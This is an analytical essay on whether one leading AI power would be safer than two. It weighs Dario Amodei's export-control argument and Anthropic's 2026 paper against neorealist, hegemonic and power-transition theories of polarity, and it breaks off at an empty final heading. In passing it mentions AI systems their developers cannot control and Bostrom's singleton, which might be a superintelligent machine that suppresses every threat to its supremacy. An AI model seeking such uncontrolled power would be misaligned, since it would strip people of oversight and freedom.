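# Would an AI world led by one power be safer than one with two? The claim and the theory of polarity

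## What does the essay claim, and what do "unipolar" and "bipolar" mean?

In international relations, polarity is the number of great powers in the world at one time. A world is unipolar if it has one great power, bipolar if it has two, and multipolar if it has three or more. Scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about which arrangement produces the fewest wars. The standard example of bipolarity is the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union. The standard example of unipolarity, and arguably the only one, is the period of American predominance that followed.

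In January 2025 Dario Amodei used the same vocabulary in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published on his own website. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. He argued that US limits on selling advanced chips to China would decide whether the world ends up with one AI power or two, and he plainly preferred one. His claim is close to "a unipolar AI world would be safer" but not identical to it, and the difference affects what evidence could count for or against him.

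### The events behind the essay

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released two models about a month apart. DeepSeek-V3 was a pretrained model, trained to predict text from an enormous body of writing. R1 added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems with checkable answers and gets better at reasoning through them. DeepSeek said V3 cost about $6 million to train, a surprisingly low figure. R1 drew a burst of public attention, and the share price of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, fell by about 17%.

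The export controls looked rather pointless if a Chinese firm could get near the frontier cheaply and with chips like Nvidia's H800. Since October 2022 the United States had barred the sale to China of chips above certain thresholds of processing power and interconnect speed, and Nvidia had designed the H800, a degraded chip, to stay within the rules, as Allen explained in *Written Testimony* to a House committee. Some in Washington drew the opposite lesson. Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, suggested at a Senate hearing that the government strengthen the controls, according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*.

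Amodei argued that the $6 million covered the training of one model but not the research behind it. Allen made the same point about the hundreds of experiments that came before the final run. Press reports, which Amodei could not confirm, said DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many. He also guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold each year. V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older for much less money, which was roughly in line with that trend. The new development was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected saving.

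### The argument, step by step

With some compression, the case for controls runs like this:

1. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Efficiency gains like DeepSeek's don't lower the bill, because companies spend whatever they save on training smarter models.
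2. Several American companies will have the chips. China cannot make comparable ones any time soon, so whether it gets millions of them depends on well-enforced export controls. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but they would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.
3. If China gets the chips, both countries will have such AI, and the world will be bipolar. Even with the two sides' AI systems at parity, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses. Together with its large industrial base, this could help it take a commanding lead in everything.
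4. If China doesn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have such AI, at least for a time, and the world will be unipolar. AI systems can eventually help build better AI systems, so a temporary lead might turn into a durable one.
5. The United States should therefore keep the controls and close the loopholes in them.

Amodei is more confident about chips than about world politics. He says American companies will "definitely" have the chips they need, and that export controls are the "only thing" that can stop China from having them too. On the geopolitical consequences, he writes "could" and "might", and he says it is unclear whether a unipolar world would last. His argument is thinnest on polarity. He cites no theory of it and no historical case, and he gives only two sentences of support for his prediction that China would pull ahead from a position of parity.

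The word "safer" does not appear in the essay. Amodei writes in a footnote that China and other authoritarian countries should share in AI's benefits for science, medicine and quality of life, but that the controls should keep them from "gaining military dominance". This goal concerns who prevails, so one could hold it while believing that pursuing it would be quite dangerous.

Amodei's comparison is really between American and Chinese predominance, rather than between one leading power and two evenly matched ones. In his unipolar world, the American side could gain a "commanding" and "long-lasting" lead. His bipolar world "would not necessarily be balanced indefinitely", and he thinks it might tip towards a Chinese "commanding lead on the global stage". Bipolarity therefore figures in his comparison mainly as a stage on the way to Chinese predominance. A reader who believes that two balanced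 superpowers keep the peace could agree with everything Amodei says about chips and disagree only about whether the balance would hold.

Amodei thinks American predominance is the better outcome because of the two countries' forms of government. He describes the Chinese state as authoritarian, responsible for human rights violations and aggressive abroad, and he expects it to be far less restrained if it matches the United States in AI. In an interview with Jordan Schneider for the podcast ChinaTalk, released in February 2025 as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he said that if China had taken a more liberal path over the previous ten or fifteen years, his view "on all of this would be completely different", according to ChinaTalk's transcript. Someone who favoured unipolarity for its own sake would not say that, because on a purely structural view it matters little which country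 dominates.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* made an early complaint that the essay offers a false choice. It granted, for argument's sake, that AI will be as powerful as Amodei expects, but denied that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are the only options. The complaint is fair about the essay itself, but in the interview Amodei considered one alternative, an agreement between the two governments. He thought it worth trying but was sceptical that it would achieve much without overwhelming evidence that AI endangers everybody; treaties might make things "10% safer". He also said that an American lead could last two years at most, so some international governance of AI will be necessary in the long run. He hoped the United States would negotiate it from strength, rather than try to crush China, which he doubted would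 work.

In the interview, Amodei also made an argument that is not in the essay. He said that if the two countries are evenly matched, neither can risk slowing down, and opponents of safety legislation in the United States can always reply that China will get ahead. A lead would give American developers time to make their systems safe. Amodei does use the word "safe" here, and he applies it to the AI systems themselves.

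### The restatement of May 2026

Anthropic made the case under its own name on 14 May 2026 in *2028*, a policy paper subtitled "Two scenarios for global AI leadership". The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the favourable scenario, the US government has tightened the chip controls and acted against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese models. In the unfavourable scenario, the government has left the loopholes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

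Most of the factual support concerns compute, meaning the advanced chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic says Chinese labs have kept up anyway through smuggled chips, rented data centres outside China, and distillation. It argues that if those routes are closed, the gap in chips will lead to a gap in models.

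The argument is recognisably that of January 2025, but it now concerns how long the United States and its allies stay ahead rather than how many powers have the models. Under the essay's definition, a unipolar AI world is one in which only the United States and its allies "have these models". In the 2026 scenario, China gets comparable models in 2029 or 2030, a year or two after American labs release theirs, so unipolarity is temporary and has to be renewed with each generation of models. Anthropic accepts this when it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. The contest has four fronts: how capable the models are, how well a country uses them at home, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. Anthropic ranks model capability first but concedes that China could win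 on the other fronts with slightly worse models.

The unfavourable scenario also closely resembles the present. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American frontier models were at least several months ahead, and the scenario it warns against has Chinese models a few months behind in 2028. So the paper is more a proposal to create a one-power world than a defence of an existing one, and an assessment of it should include any dangers in getting there.

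Anthropic gives more reasons for wanting the lead than Amodei gave in the essay. It argues that powerful AI could free an authoritarian government from its dependence on human police and informers. An overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, give Washington leverage over Beijing, and make the United States a more attractive partner, so the coalition would grow along with the lead. Close competition would press developers to release models without prudent testing, a claim that needs separate examination. Anthropic hopes to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race", but it does not say what the race would destabilize. Theorists of polarity have had trouble with that word too.

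### Anarchy and poles

Amodei told Schneider in the ChinaTalk interview that the United States and China are in "a Hobbesian international anarchy". Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought that people without a common ruler would live in permanent fear of one another. Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them, which does not imply chaos. Amodei gave the example of a US safety law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have to obey it, and each could count on the others to take the same precautions, but nobody can pass such a law for both the United States and China.

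Neorealism, the theory founded by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, explains what states do mainly by anarchy, the absence of any authority over them, and by the distribution of power among them. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that anarchy survives almost any change short of the abolition of international politics. Nuclear weapons changed how states protect themselves, and the Soviet collapse changed the number of great powers, but neither put an authority over states, and the spread of democracy to every country wouldn't either. Without such an authority, a state can't be sure that a friend will stay a friend, so it has to see to its own security. It can balance against a stronger state, either by building up its own power (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing), or it can bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger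 state. Anthropic is predicting bandwagoning when it says that a commanding lead will draw partners towards the United States.

A great power, or pole, is a state in the top rank of overall capability. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) give the conventional test, which goes back to Waltz, in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*. A pole has an especially large share of the resources states can use to achieve their goals, and it excels in every component of capability: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military might, and the competence of its institutions. Because rank is relative, no fixed quantity of warships or output makes a state a pole. They report that scholars largely agree the world had at least four poles before 1945, two by about 1950, and one by the 1990s. In 2006 the United States accounted for 46% of the world's military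 spending and roughly a quarter of its economic output.

Real systems only approximate these types. Ikenberry and colleagues note that even during the Cold War, analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union had the full set of capabilities to count as a pole. The threshold is still disputed. In an exchange in the magazine Foreign Affairs, a critic of the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth called it strange to require rough parity with the leading state. The critic pointed out that historians count Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan as great powers because they could influence the leading states' calculations and make a good showing against them in war. More states count as poles under that standard than under near-equality, so arguments about whether China is a pole are often arguments about which threshold to use.

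### What unipolarity is not

Theorists use "unipolar" in a weaker sense than everyday speech, where it suggests that one country runs the world. Ikenberry and colleagues distinguish power as resources from power as influence, and use the term only for the distribution of resources. How far the leading state gets its way is a separate question for research. Jervis (2012), in *Unipolarity*, wrote that calling the world unipolar is neither praise for American power nor an accusation of empire. He added that scholars lacked a powerful theory of how such systems work and had little evidence about them. That warning also applies to using the term to forecast the effects of AI.

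Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) distinguishes unipolarity from empire and hegemony most carefully. Unlike an empire, a unipolar system contains many legally equal states. Monteiro uses "hegemony" for a system in which the strongest state can control the external behaviour of all the others, so that hierarchy has replaced anarchy. In a unipolar system the strongest state, which he calls the unipole, has no competitor of its own rank but cannot be everywhere, and other states keep a good deal of freedom. Some can even deter it. He counts every other nuclear-armed country, from Russia and China down to North Korea, as a "major power", meaning a state that cannot project force around the globe as the unipole does but has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if attacked.

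Monteiro's definitions exclude some cases that people might call unipolar. Napoleon dominated the European continent, but the British navy outmatched his. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, but Monteiro does not call that world unipolar either, because the Soviet Union had unquestioned superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. On this view, being the only country with the most formidable technology of the day is not enough to make it the only great power.

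### Stable in which sense?

Stability can mean that a system lasts or that it is peaceful while it lasts. Monteiro, who abandons the word, shows in a footnote that Waltz changed his mind about which he meant. In 1964, arguing that a bipolar world is stable, Waltz defined stability by a system's durability and "the peacefulness of adjustment within it". In his 1979 book, *Theory of International Politics*, he kept only durability. By 1993 he was calling the earlier mixture of the two an error he had since corrected. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, returned to the 1964 definition and argued that American predominance was both durable and peaceful.

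A system can have either property without the other. States might fight constantly for centuries without the number of great powers changing, and a peaceful arrangement might end within ten years. Amodei's hope that a temporary lead could become a "durable advantage" concerns how long the lead would last. It doesn't address how many wars would take place in the meantime, or what a state that expected to be permanently behind might do before the lead became permanent. Anthropic seems to use "destabilizing" to refer to peace or accidents, since it is hardly worried that a close race would end too soon.

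### Three ideas under one word

Amodei uses "unipolar" differently from the theorists in two ways. First, his pole is a coalition, the United States and its allies, rather than a single state. This matters because the chip supply his argument relies on runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose governments have interests of their own. Second, his pole is defined by one asset, the most powerful AI models, while the theorists expect a great power to excel in all areas. The world could be unipolar in AI and bipolar in everything else, so Amodei's argument depends on whether a lead in AI would turn into a lead in general power.

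The philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton" is much stronger than the other two, but discussions of AI easily blend it into them. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) describes a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that enforces itself once enough people follow it. A singleton ends anarchy, so it could stop arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent states perhaps cannot. The end of anarchy also makes a bad singleton very dangerous. When a single state goes wrong, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries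 can serve as a model for reform, but nothing outside a singleton could help in these ways.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. One of his routes to it starts the way Amodei's unipolar world does, with somebody gaining a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI and using it to keep everyone else from catching up. He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be costly and risky in a world where opponents have significant power. Amodei does not propose a singleton, and a lead he expects to last at most two years would not create one. But the longer the imagined lead lasts, the less a reader can learn from the history of unipolarity, because in that history the other states kept their armies and freedom of action.

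"Safer" also needs defining. It can mean fewer or less destructive wars between states, which is what theorists of polarity have mostly studied. A war between great powers is impossible by definition when only one exists, so a fair comparison has to include the leading state's wars against weaker countries and the wars those countries fight among themselves. "Safer" can also mean a lower risk that an autocracy comes to dominate everyone else, which is the concern of Amodei's essay. Or it can mean fewer AI accidents, in the broad sense of harm from systems that their developers released too early or could not control. Amodei had this meaning in mind when he told Schneider that a lead would give developers time. Anthropic appeals to all three in 2026, when it writes of deterrence, automated repression and rushed releases. A single policy can make the world safer in one sense and less safe in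 another. For example, a wide American lead might lower the risk of Chinese domination and give engineers time to test their models, but also give Beijing a reason to fight before the lead grows any wider.

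## Why do neorealists think two great powers are safer than several?

Neorealists who think two great powers are safer than several mostly mean safety from war between the great powers themselves. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz, 1988) summarizes a case Waltz had been making since 1964. Under anarchy, every state arms to protect itself, and other states see this as a threat and arm in turn. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Waltz thought suspicion was normal however many great powers there were, but he claimed that two powers manage the resulting dangers better than five do.

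### One rival to watch

With only two great powers, each knows who threatens it and knows that nobody else will deal with the threat. Waltz argued that in 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, could treat the Czechoslovak crisis as a quarrel among distant people whom the British knew nothing about. President Harry Truman couldn't treat North Korea's invasion of the South that way in 1950, because a gain for the Soviet side anywhere looked like an American loss. The same vigilance led to a long series of moves and countermoves in Europe, such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin in response to the Western plan to create a West German government. Waltz found this rather reassuring. He thought that where interests conflict, "the absence of crises is more worrisome than their presence", because a crisis means that some state is resisting a change that another wants.

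Two great powers also have to rely on their own efforts. Mearsheimer developed this point in *Back to the Future* (1990), crediting Waltz's 1979 book. Among several great powers, the second-strongest can look for allies, which is cheap and quick but leaves it as far behind the leader as before. The weaker of two great powers has no other great power to ally with, so it has to build up its own forces until the gap closes. A state also controls its own arms budget better than its allies' loyalty. Mearsheimer therefore expected bipolar systems to tend towards equality, and thought equality made each side easier to deter.

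A world with more great powers also has more pairs of them that might fight. N great powers form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. Mearsheimer counted the hostile pairs in Europe, including those with small states, and found at least six before the First World War and about thirteen before the Second. More powers also make it harder for a state to judge the opposition it would face. Waltz pointed out in 2000 that a state has to estimate how well a rival coalition will hold together as well as how strong its members are. Germany misjudged its opposition in both world wars. In 1914 its leaders were unsure whether Britain would fight, and in 1939 they hoped that Britain and France would stand aside while Germany conquered Poland. Both times they failed to foresee that the United States would enter the war.

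Two powers that remain rivals for decades can learn each other's limits. According to Mearsheimer, the worst crises of the Cold War in Europe came in its first fifteen years or so. Washington and Moscow then came to understandings about Berlin, Austria, encounters between their navies, and reconnaissance satellites, which each side let the other fly. When alliances keep shifting, states have to work out such rules again with each new adversary.

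### Dragged in by allies, or leaving it to others

The neorealists' main examples of the dangers of multipolarity are the two world wars, but the great powers made opposite mistakes before them.

In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary were allies on one side, and France and Russia on the other. Each needed its partner. If Austria-Hungary had collapsed, Germany would have been alone in the middle of Europe, so Germany had to follow it into war. Any member could draw its alliance into a war without the other members being able to control it. Waltz contrasted this with the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt, hoping their American ally would have to accept it. The United States opposed them and put Britain under heavy financial pressure. It could do this because Britain and France depended on it for their security far more than it depended on them.

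In the 1930s the problem was that states held back. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. Some leaders in both countries hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would check each other or fight to exhaustion. Stalin hoped for much the same between Germany and the West, and in 1939 he signed a pact with Hitler to turn the German army west. In a bipolar world neither power can rely on another state to check its rival, because no third state is strong enough.

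Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, called the two errors chain-ganging and buck-passing. A state in a chain gang follows a reckless ally into war because it can't survive the ally's defeat. A state that passes the buck leaves others to stop an aggressor. Christensen and Snyder accepted that two great powers largely avoid both errors. But they objected that Waltz's theory doesn't predict which error several great powers will make, so when applied to particular states it could explain any policy and its opposite.

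Christensen and Snyder proposed that states rush to help their allies or hold back depending on whether their leaders think attackers or defenders have the advantage in war. If attackers win quickly, an ally may fall within weeks, so its partners must help at once and without conditions. If defenders usually hold out, a state can wait while the others wear each other down. Before 1914, Europeans remembered short, decisive wars and thought attackers had the advantage. French leaders, for instance, feared being abandoned by Russia more than being dragged into its quarrels. During a Balkan crisis in 1912, Raymond Poincaré assured the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". After the trench warfare of 1914–18, Europeans thought defenders had the advantage. Christensen and Snyder judged both beliefs almost exactly wrong for the weapons of the time.

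On this account, having several great powers was dangerous because of what their leaders believed about war, and polarity alone explains less than Waltz suggested. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) goes further and denies that chain-ganging caused the war in 1914, partly drawing on newer research into the war's origins. The neorealists don't quite agree about 1914 either. Waltz emphasises alliances that were too tight. Mearsheimer thinks Britain's commitment was too loose, and that Germany might have been more cautious early in the crisis if it had known Britain would fight. Both blame multipolarity, and the theory is difficult to test against this case because it fits either explanation.

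### Mearsheimer's forecast for Europe

Mearsheimer hoped that events would test the theory. In the summer of 1990, with Soviet control of Eastern Europe collapsing, he asked what would happen if the Cold War ended completely. In his scenario, Soviet forces go home, American and British forces leave Germany, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact stop functioning. Europe would then have four or five major powers: Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. He expected the risk of major crises and war to "increase markedly", though he thought the following decades would probably be less violent than 1900–45. He recommended that the United States keep some forces in Europe and that Germany acquire nuclear weapons.

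Part of Mearsheimer's scenario happened. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and the Soviet Union itself both dissolved in 1991. But American troops stayed in Germany, NATO took in most of Eastern Europe, and Germany did not build a bomb. Germany, France and Britain have not come close to fighting one another. Other parts of Europe became much more violent. Mearsheimer had put the deaths in Europe's wars from 1945 to 1990 at no more than about 15,000, counting only the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956 and the fighting in Cyprus in 1974. The Bosnian war of the 1990s killed about 100,000 people, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a far deadlier war. Mearsheimer's count seems to leave out civil wars, and Bosnia was partly one, but the war in Ukraine would count under any definition.

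In *The long peace, the end of the cold war* (1994), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow took the view that the forecast had already failed. The democratic industrial countries had formed what he called a security community, a group of states that no longer expect to fight one another. He took this as evidence that states can escape the security dilemma, which realists say anarchy forces on them. A neorealist can answer that Mearsheimer's conditions were not met, because the Americans never left Europe. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the violence since 1990 can't count as a successful prediction. The Cold War was also followed by American predominance, which Mearsheimer's scenario did not include, rather than by a simple shift in Europe from two great powers to several.

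### Attention, decline and proxy wars

Counting pairs of powers can also support the opposite conclusion, as Deutsch and Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964). A government has limited attention. It can devote all of it to a single rival, but four rivals would each get a quarter on average, and states seldom go to war with countries they are hardly thinking about. Deutsch and Singer also observed that every conflict in a bipolar world sets the same two sides against each other, while among several powers, opponents on one issue may be partners on the next.

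Waltz answers that close attention keeps the peace. Mearsheimer's account of the 1930s supports him, since in it Britain did not recognise the danger from Germany until 1939, and the United States did not until 1940. Both arguments could be true. Divided attention probably makes a government less likely to pick a fight, but also slower to notice that another government is preparing one. Which effect matters more would then depend on whether any state is determined to expand.

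Dale Copeland, another political scientist, makes a more damaging objection. He argues that the state most likely to start a major war is a dominant one that expects to decline and would rather fight while it is still strong. When there are several great powers, such a state may have to fight most of them, so it attacks only if it is much stronger than any other. If there are only two, it has one opponent to beat, so it can attack when they are roughly equal, and sometimes even when it is the weaker of the two. Its opponent also has no large ally to turn to if its own arming isn't enough. Copeland therefore considers self-reliance a weakness of bipolarity, whereas Mearsheimer counts it as a strength.

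Copeland's historical cases are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. In each, war came when the two powers were essentially equal. Mearsheimer set the ancient cases aside because the records are too incomplete. He conceded that his own argument "rests chiefly on deduction", since by his reckoning Europe had been multipolar from the beginnings of its state system until 1945. His reason for excluding the ancient wars is reasonable, but it leaves his side with one example, the Cold War. That example is also a problem for Copeland, because the Soviet Union fell steeply behind in the 1980s and gave up its empire without a major war, though nuclear weapons may explain why it didn't fight.

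Even Waltz accepted that two great powers tend to overreact. He thought this a lesser evil than the miscalculations of a multipolar world, since the worst he expected from it was wasted military spending and perhaps some "limited wars". The wars in Korea and Vietnam were limited for Washington and Moscow, but each killed more than a million people. Waltz's ranking makes sense only if the main aim is to prevent a third world war. Christensen and Snyder replied that bipolarity gave the superpowers no good reason to fight so hard over minor allies, and they blamed domestic politics and mistaken ideas. Waltz can't easily use that defence, since he argued that the peace holds partly because each superpower responds to every gain the other makes, and he gave Korea as an example.

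### The nuclear explanation

The long peace of the Cold War coincided with bipolarity, but also with rough military equality and nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer thought all three mattered but admitted he couldn't say how much each contributed, which nobody can determine from a single case. Waltz himself found it hard to believe that bipolarity alone had kept the peace. He thought the two sides distrusted each other so deeply that in earlier times one of their crises would probably have led to war.

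Waltz argued that a country with conventional weapons can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, even a small chance of retaliation is too much, because retaliation could destroy the attacker's cities. Each side needs a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Once both have it, neither extra warheads nor mistakes in counting them matter much. He concluded that the probability of major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero".

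If he was right about that, the number of great powers matters much less than it used to. Three or five nuclear-armed powers would deter one another for the same reason that two do, and the disasters of 1914 and 1939, when nobody had the bomb, are a poor guide to what several great powers would do today. Waltz could still say that bipolarity made a safe arrangement safer, but we can't tell from the Cold War whether it did. For Amodei's argument, this implies that whatever nuclear deterrence contributed to the peace should persist whether one country or two have the best AI models, unless AI makes it possible to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent.

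### Two AI powers

Suppose that the United States and China both have the most powerful models. Vigilance is the mechanism that carries over best to this case. When DeepSeek released R1, people in Washington called for tighter controls almost at once, and nobody there expects a third country to deal with Chinese AI. But two AI powers don't necessarily make a bipolar world. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) judged that the world was entering a period of "unbalanced multipolarity", and found little evidence that this was worse for American interests than the alternatives. If that is right, other capable states could still join either side, and coalitions would remain as uncertain as before.

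Waltz's argument about self-reliance applies poorly to AI. He noted that the American and Soviet economies had very little to do with each other, which gave the two governments fewer things to quarrel about. The American and Chinese AI industries are entangled through the routes that Anthropic wants closed, such as chip smuggling and distillation. The two countries can quarrel over export controls only because they are interdependent.

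The United States isn't self-sufficient either, since it depends on Taiwan to manufacture its advanced chips. In 1956 it could discipline Britain because it could do without British help. Its position with Taiwan may be closer to Germany's with Austria-Hungary in 1914, when the weaker partner's collapse would have been a disaster for the stronger. So chain-ganging, which neorealists associate with multipolarity, could occur in a bipolar AI world. Christensen and Snyder found that alliances tightened when leaders believed in quick, decisive victories. Leaders who believe that a short lead in AI will become permanent might well tighten their alliances in a similar way. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applied their theory to America's Asian allies and expected the US-China rivalry to leave them less room to hedge between the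 two powers.

Miscalculation is harder to assess. The superpowers could eventually count each other's missiles. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and satellite photographs later helped to show that it didn't exist. Large data centres are also visible from above, and chip sales leave records. But a model's ability also depends on algorithms and training methods, which satellites can't photograph, and a developer can keep its best model secret. In January 2025 Amodei could not confirm how many chips DeepSeek had. On the other hand, anyone can test a public model, whereas the Soviet Union could not test American missiles. Each side would probably know much more about the other's released models than about its unreleased ones.

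Errors of this kind could also do more harm than errors about warheads. Waltz called conventional weapons "relative", because their value depends on what the other side has, and nuclear weapons "absolute", because a country that has enough of them doesn't need to match its rival's. AI as Amodei describes it is relative. No known level of AI would let a country stop worrying about a rival's progress, so a government that misjudged the gap could fall behind or panic without cause.

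Waltz's tolerance of overreaction is also less convincing for AI. A government that overestimates its rival may waste money on data centres, as it might on missiles, but it may also rush its developers into releasing systems they haven't tested properly. If such systems can cause serious accidents, overreaction can be dangerous even without a war.

Waltz's theory treats each state as a single actor, whereas the most advanced American models come from several competing companies. These companies don't add to the number of great powers, because their government can make laws for all of them and they can't change sides as Italy did in the First World War. But they do make each side's intentions and capabilities harder to judge. A company might release a powerful model for commercial reasons, and Beijing might mistake the release for American policy. Washington may not know everything its own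 companies have built. Competition between the companies would also push them to move fast even if China had no AI industry. Two AI powers could have the simple rivalry that Waltz described and still develop AI at a pace that neither government had chosen.

### Two against several, not two against one

Even if the whole argument held for AI, it would not refute Amodei, because it compares two great powers with several, while he compares one with two. Mearsheimer set the one-power case aside in two footnotes. He thought no state had ever achieved hegemony over modern Europe and none was about to, and he excluded from his argument for equality any situation where one state was strong enough to dominate the rest.

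Deutsch and Singer defined a system as stable only if no single nation became dominant, so a one-power world would count as unstable even if it had no wars. Waltz instead objected to unipolarity because he thought that unchecked power was dangerous whoever held it, and that other states would combine against it.

His mechanisms for comparing two powers with several give a mixed answer when applied to a single power. Those that depend on resistance count against it, since a lone great power has no equal to watch it or match its arms, but those that depend on numbers count in its favour, since it has no other great power to fight.

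## Why do others think one dominant power is safer?

Some theorists think that the worst wars begin when states are unsure which of them leads the international system, and that one clearly dominant state prevents such wars by removing the doubt. Neorealists believe nearly the opposite, that two equal powers deter each other best. The case for dominance is the strongest support for Amodei's position in international relations theory, although he doesn't cite it.

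### Gilpin's unchallenged leader

The American political scientist Robert Gilpin took the idea from Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta in the fifth century BC. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) calls a system stable if it can change without threatening the vital interests of the dominant states and so causing war among them. Such a system has a clear hierarchy with an unchallenged leader. Gilpin calls this leader a hegemon, but he uses the word more loosely than Monteiro does, since Sparta led Greece without controlling Athens.

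The hierarchy weakens because states grow at different rates. A lesser state gains power faster than the rest and comes into conflict with the leader. Other states side with one of the two until any gain for one side is a loss for the other. A small crisis can then start a war over who leads the system. The war produces a new hierarchy, and the process begins again. Gilpin counts three such wars in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War. Waltz thought bipolarity could last, but Gilpin describes it as the final stage before such a war.

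New technology can speed the process up. Power in early Greece rested on farming and land armies, which suited Sparta. Then navies, trade and fortified walls became more important, which suited Athens. Sparta could not adapt, because its economy depended on slave labour and its rulers feared a revolt. Eventually the Spartans believed that Athens would keep gaining on them, and that they only had to decide when to fight. Some historians think Athenian power had peaked by then, but the Spartans acted on what they believed.

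AI might change the basis of power in a similar way. On Gilpin's theory, it would be most dangerous if it favoured a challenger, as sea power favoured Athens. If the United States gained the most from it, AI would reinforce the existing hierarchy. One can read Amodei's essay as a proposal to ensure this. But Gilpin admits that his theory can't predict when a war will come, who will start it or what will follow, and that it doesn't meet a strict standard of falsifiability. He also meant it only for rare wars over leadership, and thought most wars come from ordinary distrust and escalation.

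According to hegemonic stability theory, a dominant state keeps order as well as peace. *On American Hegemony, Part III*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes the theory's strongest form as the claim that an international order can last only if a dominant power makes and enforces the rules. Gilpin's example is Britain after 1815, whose navy and commercial interests kept world trade on market principles during a century of relative peace. But Gilpin also describes an equilibrium among the continental powers for the first half of that period, so the peace on land may have come from a balance of power rather than from Britain's dominance at sea.

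Amodei hopes the United States will negotiate AI rules from a position of strength. This is a version of hegemonic stability, but the lead he expects may be too short to enforce those rules.

### Danger near parity

Power transition theory, as summarised by the online publication E-International Relations, makes the narrower claim that the risk of major war is highest when a rising power that is dissatisfied with the international order reaches parity with the dominant state or overtakes it. In this account, a dominant state usually sits at the top of the international system and sustains an order that suits it, but countries grow unevenly, so new powers keep rising. A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it against the record of modern wars in *The War Ledger* (1980).

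When the leader is much stronger, the challenger puts up with rules it dislikes because it would lose a war, and the leader doesn't need a war because the rules already favour it. When the two are about equal, the challenger may think it can win and rewrite the rules, and the leader may think it can still stop this. Organski and Kugler look mainly at economic, social and political growth inside the two countries, whereas the older balance-of-power theories give more weight to alliances.

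Power transition theorists expect peace when one state is far ahead and danger when a rival catches up. According to the publisher's description of *Parity and War*, a later collection by scholars of this school, American guidance could "insure peace for the next century". Some critics of Amodei have mistakenly cited this theory as a warning against a wide American lead, on the grounds that hegemony provokes other states to balance against it. That prediction comes from Waltz and other balance-of-power theorists.

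The critics would have a stronger argument if they warned about a shrinking lead. If American models are a year or two ahead and Chinese developers then close the gap, the dangerous period has only been postponed. The theory also concerns overall national power. China's economy is already larger than the American one after adjusting for prices, so a power transition theorist might say the two states are already near parity. A lead in AI would then reduce the danger only if it widened the gap in overall power.

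Dissatisfaction matters as well as parity. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, and power transition theorists explain this by saying that the Americans were broadly content with the British-led order. The explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if contentment could be measured before knowing whether a war took place. The role of dissatisfaction also complicates the case for export controls, which might keep China weaker than it would otherwise be but might also make it angrier about an order in which Washington decides who may buy chips.

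The Cold War looks like a counterexample, since two superpowers faced each other for forty years without fighting. A power transition theorist can reply that the Soviet economy never caught up with the American one, so the two were never really equal. Waltz and Mearsheimer thought the superpowers' rough military equality helped to keep the peace. One group credits inequality and the other equality for the same peace, partly because they measure power differently.

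### No rival can hope to win

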